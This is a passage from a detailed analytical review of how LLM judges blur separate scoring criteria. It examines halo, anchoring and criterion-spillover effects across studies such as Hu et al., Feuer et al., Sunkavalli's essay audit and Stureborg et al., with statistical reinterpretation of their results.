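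Imperfect edits could easily explain small drops of 0.2 or so, but large drops are harder to explain this way. For a drop of 2.78 in grammaticality to be correct, GPT-4 would have had to fill most of the 1,000 texts with grammatical errors while changing the facts. The annotators saw no loss of grammaticality in the four texts they checked. Simple rules, without GPT-4, generated the spelling mistakes, word exchanges, sentence exchanges and sentence deletions, yet the spelling mistakes still lowered non-contradiction by 1.22 points. A misspelling can occasionally change a meaning, but probably not often enough to justify a drop that large.

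### Changing or removing the definition

Vague definitions probably don't explain this result, because GPT-3.5's scores dropped by almost the same amounts however detailed the definitions were. Hu and colleagues tested five versions of the definition for each criterion. The shortest gave little more than the criterion's name, as in "whether the target text is fluent". The longest listed typical faults or described what each score from 1 to 5 meant.

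The annotators, by contrast, did use the definitions. Their answers matched the tree in 77% of combinations when they had only the name, and in 94% when they had the detailed definition. The extra detail was therefore usable, but GPT-3.5 mostly relied on the name, which rules out vague wording as the main cause of the spillover. Detailed definitions still helped the model a little. They made the drops that should be large somewhat larger, made scores on different criteria less alike, and mattered for unfamiliar names such as non-hallucination.

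Next, they removed some or all of the criterion, leaving only its definition, only its name, the single word "Aspect", or nothing. Grammatical errors and contradictions still lowered the scores. A judge with no criterion can reasonably score overall quality, so its scores in the empty condition aren't mistakes in themselves. But they resemble the scores that GPT-3.5 gave when it had a criterion, so it's unlikely that a word in the definitions, such as "correct", accidentally led it to consider grammar or facts. More likely, the judge penalizes these two faults by default, in addition to judging whatever the criterion asks for.

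A missing instruction was not the main reason judges lowered the wrong scores. When Hu and colleagues explicitly told the judge to use only the given criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. Hints to consider or disregard a specific problem had no obvious effect. The researchers also had the judge list the relevant errors and their severity before scoring, check its own draft against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria. These all helped to varying degrees, but none had a generally significant effect. Chehbouni and colleagues read the results as evidence of poor discriminant validity, which seems right for these three models.

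### Damage tests on newer judges

Few experiments seem to have repeated this design on models from 2025 or 2026. Many tests edit a text or a prompt and check whether the verdict changes. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, builds on existing ones, including some that inject faults to see whether the judge detects them and others that paraphrase the prompt to see whether the verdict stays the same. A judge could pass both kinds of test and still lower the score for the wrong criterion.

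One later study does damage qualities separately. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) edited research papers and had LLMs review them. The edits targeted a paper's contribution, its soundness (whether its methods support its claims) or its presentation:

- Exaggerated claims of novelty lowered all the scores by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, and none of the drops was significant.
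- Leaving out key details of the method did not significantly lower the soundness score.
- Typos and disorganisation lowered the overall score by 0.04 and soundness by 0.01.

The edits caused almost no spillover here, but only because they had almost no effect on any score, as with GPT-3.5 and coherence. The edits also may not have warranted lower scores. Boasting about a paper's novelty doesn't reduce its contribution, so a reviewer who left the contribution score unchanged may have been right. A few typos in a long paper do proportionally much less damage than a misspelling in every sentence of a short summary.

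*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also found that judges tended to give similar scores across dimensions even when a text was objectively weaker on some. The judges in that study included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Changing the criterion instead of the text

More of the recent experiments keep the text fixed and change what the judge has to look for. In Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, the judge chooses between two short, true biographies of the same person that differ in one fact. One might mention the person's work on happiness and the other their work on management. The rubric gives one fact more weight. Each pair comes with four rubrics: a base version, two paraphrases, and a counterfactual that reverses the weights and therefore the winner. A judge that follows the rubric should keep its choice under the paraphrases and switch under the counterfactual.

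Uyar tested two small open models on 600 such pairs, presenting the biographies in both orders and combining the results:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base version correct | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| All four versions correct | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Counterfactual correct, if base correct | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Both paraphrases correct, if base correct | 89.6% | 77.5% |

The third row is better evidence than the gap between the first two, which Uyar emphasises. Some gap is expected because four right answers are harder to get than one. A judge that made independent errors at Qwen's rate would get all four right only 38% of the time. The third row shows that when Llama had chosen correctly under the base rubric, it chose correctly under the reversed one less than half the time, slightly worse than chance. Both models did better when the rubric was reworded than when its meaning changed.

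Much of this comes from the order of the biographies rather than criterion confusion. Llama changed its choice in 94% of cases when the biographies swapped places, usually because it picked whichever came first. Uyar manually audited 50 failures per model and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order. Only 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were attributed to a failure to follow the criterion, though the audit counted failures with both causes under order. The task was also designed to be a close call. In an easier task, where the criterion was an answer key and the counterfactual version swapped in a different answer, the models got all four versions right 98% and 97% of the time.

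When the prompt emphasized strict adherence to the criterion, Qwen improved and got all four biography versions right 67% of the time. Llama's rate fell to 13%, and it chose the first biography in 99% of prompts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes/no criteria written by clinicians. A classifier could predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. That might only mean that some criteria are harder to meet, so the researchers had another model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same response under both versions. Its verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another.

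These figures may overstate how often the judge was wrong, because nearly all the failures were of one type. In the first set, the judge found both versions violated in 82.4% of cases and both satisfied in only 0.8%. Both versions can in fact be violated. For example, if the original criterion is "states the correct dose" and the reversed one is "states an incorrect dose", a response that never mentions a dose violates both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversals by hand, but unless the two versions are exact opposites, the judge can be right to find both violated.

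They also reversed the test, using a fixed criterion and two responses, one written to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing would give 25% for each. This is a poor result, though the judge is a 7-billion-parameter model, which was small even when it came out.

Stronger judges respond when the rule changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) loosened the policy that judges used to label content as safe or unsafe. For every judge, including GPT-5.4-mini, at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should. This doesn't show that enough verdicts changed, because a judge that changed only one verdict in a hundred could still have 100% of its changes go in the right direction. The study also found that listing the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe",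 which shouldn't matter, moved three of the judges toward "safe". The evidence was clear for GPT-5.4-mini (p = 0.003) and marginal for the other two.

A few results suggest that judges can react to the form of a criterion as well as its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the direction of the scoring scale. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its original verdicts was 0.808 after the reversal, compared with 0.977 when it repeated the task unchanged. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which used Korean customer-support dialogues, judges from different companies agreed no better than chance on one criterion when it was worded negatively in Korean. That result rests on 12 dialogues, and the paper calls it unstable.

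### When people prefer different responses on different criteria

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on models from 2025. It tested 25 models that can judge responses to images as well as text. Annotators compared pairs of unedited responses and said which was better on each of several criteria, such as factuality or expressiveness. In 315 of the 425 pairs, they preferred one response on some criteria and the other on the rest. The models then judged the same pairs, one criterion at a time.

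A judge that ignored the named criterion would prefer the same response every time. Xiong and colleagues tested for this on pairs where annotators preferred different responses on different criteria. On open-ended tasks, such as describing an image, GPT-5 split its choices in 63% of these pairs and chose the same response on every criterion in the other 37%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split its choices in 67%. With three criteria, which is close to the average, coin tosses would split 75% of the time. On reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems with diagrams, GPT-5 split its choices in 79% of pairs.

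They also counted how often a judge got both criteria right when the annotators' preferences on the two conflicted. GPT-5 did so 38.5% of the time on open-ended tasks. Its accuracy on single criteria was 68.5%, so it would have got both right about 47% of the time if its errors were independent. We would expect this shortfall if its preference on one criterion influenced its preference on the other, or if a general preference influenced both. But the comparison is rough, because the 68.5% includes pairs without conflict. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini got both right 65.8% of the time, almost exactly what independent errors would give. Confusion therefore probably depends on the task as well as the model.

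These pairs are harder than usual because Xiong and colleagues threw out every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, and favoured pairs with conflicts. The percentages therefore don't measure how often GPT-5 would confuse criteria in ordinary use. We also can't use them to work out which property of a response caused the confusion, as we could if one quality of a text had been damaged.

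Training a judge on overall preferences did not reliably help. On the open-ended tasks, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer on every criterion in 64% of the conflicting pairs. Of two judges built on it, UnifiedReward did so in 83% and R1-Reward in 54%. *RewardAnything* (2025) found a related weakness in conventional reward models, which use a fixed set of learned preferences to score responses for training. These models often struggled when the prompt stated a principle that differed from those preferences. A reward model trained to follow stated principles did about as well as GPT-4.1.

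## Do judges' scores collapse into one overall impression?

If one overall impression set every score, a developer could replace a five-criterion rubric with a single question. The editing experiments show that particular faults, such as contradicting the source, can lower scores on criteria they shouldn't affect, but they don't settle whether one impression sets all the scores. The evidence for that general collapse comes mainly from comparisons of chatbot answers and from marks for student essays.

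### Which criteria drove the verdict in 2024

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a crowd-sourced platform where people compare models' answers. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. LMSYS (2024) introduced the benchmark and assessed it by whether it agrees with human preferences and whether it can confidently tell models apart. A judge could do well on both measures using only an overall impression, and the original prompt requires only one verdict.

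Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, gave the judge a rubric with five criteria:

- Correctness: the facts are right, there are no typos, and the answer follows all the user's instructions.
- Completeness: the answer contains everything its audience needs to understand it.
- Safety: the answer leaves out anything illegal or harmful.
- Conciseness: the answer doesn't ramble.
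- Style: the vocabulary and sentences are varied, the tone is friendly, and there are no long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries.

In one call, the judge rates which answer is better on each criterion, and by how much, on a five-point scale. It then gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt forbids mixing the criteria, but the rubric builds in some correlation between them. The definitions overlap because correctness includes obeying instructions about style, and the prompt states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

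The study used four judges, all now superseded: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average correlations, across the models being judged, between each criterion and the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | .999 |
| Completeness | .963 |
| Correctness | .881 |
| Safety | .727 |
| Conciseness | .114 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that the judges implicitly gave style and completeness the most weight. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would also fit a judge that formed an overall impression and gave it as the style score. The answers fit the second explanation better. The researchers describe the output of a small model that outranked GPT-4 as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. One answer from the top-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!", gives a series of lists, and closes with a summary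 and "Good luck!". Nearly all of this goes against the rubric's definition of style. If the judges still gave such answers high marks for style, they probably weren't applying the definition.

Style also comes last in the rubric, so the judge normally scores it just before giving the verdict and may have anchored the verdict on the style score. Reordering the criteria would test this.

The researchers also altered the top model's answers and measured how much its overall score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

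| Change to every answer | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm lowered the overall score much more than a false statement did, but it was also a larger change. In an answer about building a chatbot, the factual edit only changed advice to normalise some data into advice not to. The sarcastic version mocked the user throughout, which broke the explicit requirement for a friendly tone. Compression removed explanations as well as padding, so the compressed answers may have deserved lower marks for completeness. The table also covers only the overall score, so it can't show whether sarcasm lowered the correctness score.

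A factor analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments found that three of the five criteria had largely merged. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on the same factor, and the full set of loadings implies correlations of roughly 0.81 to 0.90 among them. Conciseness correlated at about −0.28 with completeness and style, and safety correlated at less than 0.2 with every other criterion. Feuer and colleagues found safety's low correlations troubling, but they may only mean that few of the questions raised a safety issue. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with others.

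### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

In 2025, Feuer and colleagues returned to the same benchmark with almost the same rubric. Their four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two open models that can write out their reasoning before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93 for most pairs. Five criteria make ten pairs, and the highly correlated ones could be the six that don't involve conciseness, so conciseness may still have been separate, as in the earlier study.

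They also measured schematic adherence, the share of variance in the overall verdict that the criterion scores explain. To calculate it, they fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the verdict from the five scores:

verdict = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + error

The explained share is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their mean)

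R² is 1 if the formula reproduces every verdict, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average verdict. A second version of the formula adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, in case the judge combines the criteria in a more complex way. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values. The table also gives the share of criterion scores that the software failed to extract from the judge's reply.

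| Judge | R², simple formula | R², with squares and products | Unexplained | Failed extractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .703 | .738 | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .518 | .554 | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | .459 | .481 | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | .369–.376 | .394–.400 | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | .260 | .292 | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
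| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | .068–.101 | .095–.126 | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

For DeepSeek without reasoning, knowing all five criterion scores barely helped predict the verdict. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the scores left a quarter of the variance in the verdict unexplained.

This result is surprising if the judges' scores reflect a halo effect. If one overall impression determined both the criterion scores and the verdict, the criterion scores would predict the verdict very well. GPT-4o-mini comes closest to that pattern, and DeepSeek is furthest from it.

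### Why the criteria can match each other and miss the verdict

Scores on different criteria can be nearly interchangeable and still explain very little of the verdict. Suppose all five scores are copies of one impression, and the verdict correlates with that impression at only 0.32. The scores then correlate perfectly with each other, but all five together explain no more of the variance in the verdict than one would, which is 0.32², or about 10%. Something outside the rubric, or chance, must account for the rest.

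Averaging could also explain the correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues don't specify whether these are between scores for single answers or between models' average scores, and averaging can raise a correlation substantially. Suppose scores on two criteria share only the model's general strength, which has variance 0.1, and each also has independent variance of 1 from question to question. The correlation over single answers is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. Over averages of 500 questions, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 1/500), or 0.98. The regression explains single verdicts, so both findings could hold.

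The 2024 data suggest that averaging contributed to the high correlations. In GPT-4o's single judgments, safety had almost no relation to the other criteria. Most of the ten pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so some of those pairs must include safety or conciseness, which would be surprising without averaging. The range of models would also raise the correlations, even if the judge distinguished the criteria perfectly. The models ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters that presumably loses on almost every criterion.

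The prompt could also lower schematic adherence. Under the 2025 version, the judge must consider how much each criterion matters for the question, but the main regression uses the same weights for every question. Suppose a judge bases its verdict on correctness for half the questions and on style for the other half. If the two criteria have equal variance and correlate at ρ, the best fixed weights explain (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. That is only 50% when ρ is 0, even though the judge followed the prompt. With five uncorrelated criteria, each deciding a fifth of the verdicts, the explained share falls to 20%. But if the criteria correlate at 0.93 across single answers, the two-criterion judge leaves only 3.5% unexplained. Changing weights can therefore be a major explanation for low adherence only if the criteria are fairly distinct in single judgments. Feuer and colleagues also defined separate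 weights for clusters of similar questions, which would be a fairer test of this prompt.

Chance is harder to separate out. Random errors in the criterion scores can't explain why a verdict departs from them, because the judge has already written those scores when it reaches the verdict. But the unexplained variance could still come from randomness in the verdict itself or from a consistent preference for something the rubric doesn't mention. Running the judge twice on each pair of answers would help distinguish the two, because the unexplained parts of the two verdicts should be uncorrelated if they are pure noise and positively correlated if the judge has a stable hidden preference.

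Ties probably explain only a little. The judge is told to choose a tie when in doubt, and the verdict has only five possible values, so even a judge that averaged its criterion scores exactly would have to round. Rounding to the nearest point adds an error variance of about 1/12, which is 8% of the total if the verdicts have a standard deviation of one point, and more if they cluster around a tie. Where all the criteria and the verdict are ties, the scores agree perfectly and the formula fits them.

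Failed score extraction does not explain the main pattern either. When the software can't find a score, it records a tie. GPT-4o-mini almost never had this problem, but its unexplained share was still 26.2%. For QwQ without reasoning, the failure rate ranged from 0.8% to 5.2% across different sets of models, while the unexplained share stayed at about 60%. GPT-3.5's failures were mostly on safety, where a third of the scores were missing.

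DeepSeek's failures were frequent enough to matter, but not enough to leave about 90% unexplained. If a judge's verdicts matched its criterion scores perfectly, replacing a random 17% of those scores with ties while keeping the verdicts would lower the explained share to 83% if the average score is a tie, or to 71% if the average is one standard deviation from a tie. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the explained share was only 9.5% to 12.6%. All the scores in a reply seem to have failed together, which also makes the criteria look more alike, but this effect is small too. With a 13.5% failure rate and an average one standard deviation from a tie, unrelated criteria would correlate at only about 0.12.

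DeepSeek's verdicts seem to have depended little on its criterion scores. For GPT-4o-mini, rounding and changing weights could account for much of the unexplained quarter. These are small or old models, and the study doesn't show how well a current frontier model's verdict follows its criteria.

The benchmark's published rankings hide all of this because they convert wins and losses into one strength rating per model. The simple formula explains 99.8% of the variance in those ratings, which Feuer and colleagues regard as false stability. The close fit is probably due in part to the small number of models. No set in the study has more than 12, and the formula has six coefficients. If each model supplies one data point, even random numbers would often fit well. Adding squares and products brings the number of coefficients to 21, enough to fit 12 points perfectly, so the reported R² of 1.000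 would be meaningless.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The Arena-Hard studies have no human scores on the same criteria, so they can't show whether people would have kept the criteria further apart. Sunkavalli made that comparison with student essays in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The preprint covered 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from the 2012 ASAP collection. The 12 judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and included Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays were scored.

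Each judge scored an ENEM essay on all five official competencies in one call, using a scale from 0 to 200 in steps of 40 for each competency. Replies could not exceed 100 tokens, so the judges had no room to explain their scores first. Sunkavalli then calculated each judge's residual halo, the correlation that remained between its scores after the Rasch model's adjustments.

Each ENEM essay had only one set of human scores, with no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore took the human baseline from ASAP essay sets 7 and 8, in which two trained raters had scored each essay on several traits. Sunkavalli hypothesized that the judges' residual halo would exceed the human raters' by more than .10.

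The judges' mean was .264 and the pooled human figure was .148. The difference of .116 exceeded the required margin of .10, so the hypothesis passed, but the result is fragile. The human figure averages two very different groups, with values of .00 to .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8. Four judges with values of .38 to .49 raise the judges' mean, and the judges' median of .22 would have missed the margin. Only five of the 12 judges met the margin individually, and the plan had not specified the exact rule for passing.

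The plan was also pre-registered in a slightly weaker sense than usual. Sunkavalli froze it before collecting data, but in records the author controlled, and uploaded it to a public archive only afterwards. No one else has confirmed when it was frozen.

### Why the comparison with people reversed

A reviewer pointed out that the judges and the humans had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the 11 remaining judges score the traits in ASAP sets 7 and 8, and fitted one model per set to the judges and the human raters together. The direction of the difference reversed:

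| Comparison | Judges | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original: judges on ENEM, raters on ASAP | mean .264 | .00–.07 (set 7), .26 (set 8) |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | median .19, range .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | median .37, range .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two raters, and the other judges were below both.

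The reversal came almost entirely from the human figures, which rose steeply because adding the judges changed the estimates of essay quality. The judges' figures in the new comparison lie on either side of their old mean.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every rater adds a personal impression with variance 0.5 to all four criterion scores for an essay, plus independent errors with variance 1. If the true quality were known, each rater's residual halo would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Estimating quality as the average of all the essay's scores lowers that figure. With two raters, half of each rater's impression ends up in the quality estimate, and the residual halo is 0.11. With 13 raters who are just as prone to halo, it is 0.31.

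The original comparison had this imbalance because the model for the humans used only two raters per essay set, while the model for the ENEM essays included both 12 judges and the human scores. The comparison therefore probably understated human halo relative to the judges'.

The second comparison may instead be unfair to the humans. With 11 judges and two humans, the judges largely determine what counts as an essay's quality. Suppose they all undervalue an unconventional essay, and a human rater correctly gives it one point more on every trait. The model counts this consistent deviation toward the human's halo. Using the same essays doesn't solve this problem.

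Sunkavalli considers the second comparison the better estimate but calls the question unresolved, partly because the figures are sensitive to calibration. The check was also made after the first result was known, and Sunkavalli admits it might not have been made if the original hypothesis had clearly failed. Sunkavalli calls for a preregistered replication in which LLM judges and people use the same instrument.

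The audit gives stronger evidence that the judges had some halo than it does on whether they had more or less than people. All 12 judges had positive residual halo on ENEM, from .15 to .49. Some of this could come from real links between the competencies that a single quality estimate misses. But scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the residual halo for the cheaper judges, which would not have happened if it all came from real links.

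The amount of halo varied widely between models. It was .15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and .16 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with .38 for the older Llama 3.3. Newer versions did not always have less halo. It was .25 for Amazon's Nova Lite and .49 for its successor.

### Human evaluators merge criteria too

The human scores are a poor example of scoring each criterion separately. Before adjustment for essay quality, the trained ASAP raters' trait scores correlated with one another at .54 to .74. On ENEM, the LLM judges' scores correlated at .48 to .79 and the human scores at .64. These correlations partly reflect real links between the skills. After adjustment, the human ENEM scores still had a residual halo of .48, higher than that of all but one judge, although the judges' scores again dominated the estimate of essay quality.

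Human raters can merge criteria too, as SummEval's crowd workers and Thorndike's army officers did. SummEval's experts distinguished fluency from consistency on the same summaries the crowd workers rated, which suggests that expertise, or at least careful instruction and review, can greatly reduce this merging.

Some of this merging may come from the criteria themselves. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an analysis of 165 papers that used 204 names for qualities of a text. The analysis reduced these to 71 distinct criteria and found that researchers used "fluency" to mean 15 different criteria. An evaluator who lowers a fluency score because of a factual error may be applying a different idea of fluency, particularly if the instructions don't define it.

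Many human evaluations don't separate the criteria. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), 377 crowd workers read pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. These preferences are useful for comparing models, but they record only one overall judgment. An LLM judge can agree closely with them even when its criterion scores are nearly identical, so this agreement is no evidence that the judge distinguishes between criteria.

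The evidence supports a partial halo effect in LLM judges that varies widely between models, but not a complete collapse into one overall impression. It doesn't establish whether LLM judges are better or worse than people. A fairer comparison would give trained human raters and current LLM judges the same essays, each edited to damage a single quality. The edits would then determine which score should fall, so neither group's scores would be used as the standard for the other.

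## Does scoring criteria together distort them, and does scoring them apart help?

In joint scoring, every score the judge writes becomes input for the next one. Some of the similarity between criterion scores on Arena-Hard and in Sunkavalli's essays could therefore come from asking for all the scores in one answer. If so, scoring each criterion in a separate call should reduce the similarity, though it costs more.

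### Four scores in one GPT-4 output

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of .979, compared with .315 for the human scores. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.

Stureborg and colleagues don't specify what they computed the correlation over. If they used single summaries, GPT-4's two scores were nearly identical. With a standard deviation of two points, for instance, the scores could differ by one point in only about one summary in six. If they first averaged the scores for each of the 16 summarisation systems, .979 would be less remarkable, because averaging can raise a correlation greatly. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit also scored criteria together, though on essays rather than summaries, and their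 criteria correlated at only .48 to .79 before any adjustment.

The human correlation of .315 is probably too low to use as a standard. The experts disagreed, which weakens any correlation between their coherence and consistency scores. Stureborg and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and got .559 for coherence and .899 for consistency. If we treat these as reliabilities, the corrected correlation is .315/√(.559 × .899), or about .44. The experts' consistency scores also varied little, which limits the correlation further. They gave most summaries a 4 or 5, while GPT-4 gave low scores much more often.

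Even if .979 is right for single summaries, it can't separate anchoring from halo. Suppose GPT-4's consistency score is a mixture of its coherence score, with weight *b*, and the consistency score it would have given alone, with weight 1 − *b*. If these have equal variances and correlate at ρ, the two scores in the output correlate at

r = (b + (1 − b)ρ) / √(b² + (1 − b)² + 2b(1 − b)ρ)

With ρ = .315, this gives .979 when *b* is about 0.81, which would mean that GPT-4 moves its consistency score four-fifths of the way to its coherence score. But the earlier formula for halo, r = (ρ + v)/(1 + v), also gives .979 when *v* is about 31.6. In that case, neither score influences the other, and an overall impression accounts for 97% of the variance in both. Many combinations of anchoring and halo would fit equally well.

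Stureborg and colleagues also found a large gap between the consistency scores that followed high coherence scores and those that followed low ones. This comparison has the same problem, because the two groups contain different summaries. The more coherent summaries may also have been more consistent, or GPT-4 may have been disposed to score them higher overall before it wrote anything.

### Moving coherence down the list

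The order of the criteria could help to distinguish the two explanations. An overall impression should affect the coherence score about equally wherever coherence comes in the list, whereas anchoring needs an earlier score. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score all four criteria in one output, with coherence in each of the four positions, and compared its coherence scores with the experts':

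| Position of coherence | Kendall's τ with experts |
|---|---|
| First | .400 |
| Second | .391 |
| Third | .359 |
| Fourth | .368 |

The decline fits anchoring, but it is small. Ignoring ties, GPT-3.5 and the experts put 70% of pairs in the same order at a τ of .400 and 68.4% at .368. Agreement also rose slightly between the third and fourth positions. The results have no confidence intervals. With 1,600 summaries, each τ has a standard error of around 0.02, but the differences between positions are probably more precise because every position used the same summaries. Changing the scale from 1–5 to 1–10 raised GPT-4's average τ from .339 to .428, nearly three times the size of the drop from first to fourth position.

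Agreement with experts is also an indirect measure of anchoring. If the earlier scores are good, they might pull the coherence score toward the experts' score, so a judge could anchor without becoming less accurate. A judge might also do worse on later criteria for other reasons. I therefore read the table as weak evidence that order affected GPT-3.5's coherence scores, probably for the worse, and not as an estimate of how strongly it anchored.

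Stureborg and colleagues recommended scoring only one criterion per call. They tested this together with several other recommendations on RoSE, another collection of summaries. But they scored the RoSE summaries on only one criterion, how much of the important content a summary covers, so the test couldn't show whether separating the criteria had helped.

On SummEval, GPT-4's joint and separate scores for the same summaries agreed at an average alpha of .513, compared with .587 for repeated samples. So switching between joint and separate scoring changed the scores only somewhat more than sampling again did.

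### Forcing the first score

To isolate anchoring, an experimenter can choose the first score and let the judge give the second. The judge receives the text and a rubric with two criteria, accuracy and fluency. The experimenter then writes the start of the judge's answer, "Accuracy: 2. Fluency:", and the model continues as if it had written the 2 itself. If the experimenter can see the model's probability for each possible fluency score, there is no need to rely on one sampled answer. The expected score is

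E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

The experimenter repeats this with every accuracy score from 1 to 5, on many texts.

If the text stays the same and only the forced accuracy score changes, any change in the fluency score must come from the accuracy score and not from halo, as with a random score shown in the prompt. Forcing the same accuracy score on a true and a false version of a summary would instead isolate halo or direct confusion.

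One weakness of this test is that the judge might almost never give some of the forced scores itself, such as a 5 for accuracy on an obviously false summary. How it responds to having such a score in its own answer may not carry over to normal use.

Random sampling allows a less intrusive version of this test. At a temperature above 0, a judge may give the same summary a 6 for coherence on one run and an 8 on another. If the judge writes its scores immediately, the runs differ only in the coherence score up to that point, so any difference in the average consistency score that follows is an effect of the coherence score.

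This version also addresses the defence that one score is legitimate evidence about another. Random variation in the judge's score carries no information about the summary, so an ideal judge would ignore it. GPT-4's repeated scores varied enough for this analysis, but Stureborg and colleagues ran neither version.

Judges that reason before answering are harder to test for anchoring. They may determine all their scores during the reasoning. The anchor would then be in the reasoning too, and changing the first score in the final answer could miss its effect.

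### The same essays in separate calls

Sunkavalli compared joint and separate scoring on the same essays. After the main audit, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 ENEM essays with a separate call for each of the five competencies, for 3,750 calls in total. Median residual halo was .31 with joint scoring and .16 with separate scoring, and it fell for five of the six judges.

Anchoring is the most obvious explanation for the half of the correlation that disappeared. The judges had no room to write an analysis, so almost the only new input for each later score was the scores before it. Separate calls might also weaken the correlation by making scores noisier, but this explanation is less likely because noise alone would have to double the variance of the residuals to halve the correlation.

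The remaining .16 can't come from anchoring on the judge's own scores, since the input contained none. It could reflect real links between the competencies, an overall impression of the essay, or direct confusion of one competency with another. Confusion can persist across separate calls, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because the judge still reads the whole text.

Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after registering the study, and ran it on one set of essays without any of the more expensive judges. The test measured halo but not accuracy. Scores can become less alike without becoming more correct, for example if the judge adds a different random error to each one.

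### Why model rankings can stay the same

Feuer and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite on Arena-Hard Auto. They had the judge score correctness, conciseness and style each in isolation, for 12 models and with two baselines. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They concluded that the problems they had found, such as the very high correlations between criteria, were not caused by joint scoring.

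A stable ranking doesn't establish that. A model's rank depends on its average over 500 questions, while Sunkavalli's residual halo concerns single essays, after an adjustment for their overall quality. Joint scoring can have a large effect on single texts and none on the order of the averages. Suppose it moves each style score halfway toward the correctness score:

| | Correctness | Style, scored separately | Style, scored jointly |
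|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The style ranking is the same in both columns. But if correctness and style scores have equal variances and a correlation of .30 across individual answers when the judge scores them separately, the formula above gives a correlation of .81 when the judge scores them jointly.

The change in absolute scores is even easier to reconcile with a stable ranking. If joint scoring raises every model's score by half a point, the ranking stays the same. Sunkavalli found that judges' general severity depends on how the rubric divides up the task. When 11 judges gave 125 ENEM essays one overall score instead of five competency scores, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, rising for some judges and falling for others.

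Anchoring can change a ranking when the models have different strengths. Suppose one model averages 4 for correctness and 2 for conciseness, and another averages 3 for both. Scored separately, the second model is a point ahead on conciseness. If joint scoring moves each conciseness score halfway toward the correctness score, both models get a 3 for conciseness. Stronger anchoring would put the first model, which is wordier, ahead on conciseness.

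Feuer and colleagues isolated three criteria, including conciseness, so the stable ranking is some evidence against very strong anchoring. But models that did well on one criterion may also have mostly done well on the others. The gaps between the strongest and weakest models were wide enough that even a lot of distortion would not have reversed their order. Eight of the 12 models had 8 billion parameters, and their order could have changed even though the overall ranking was "largely" stable.

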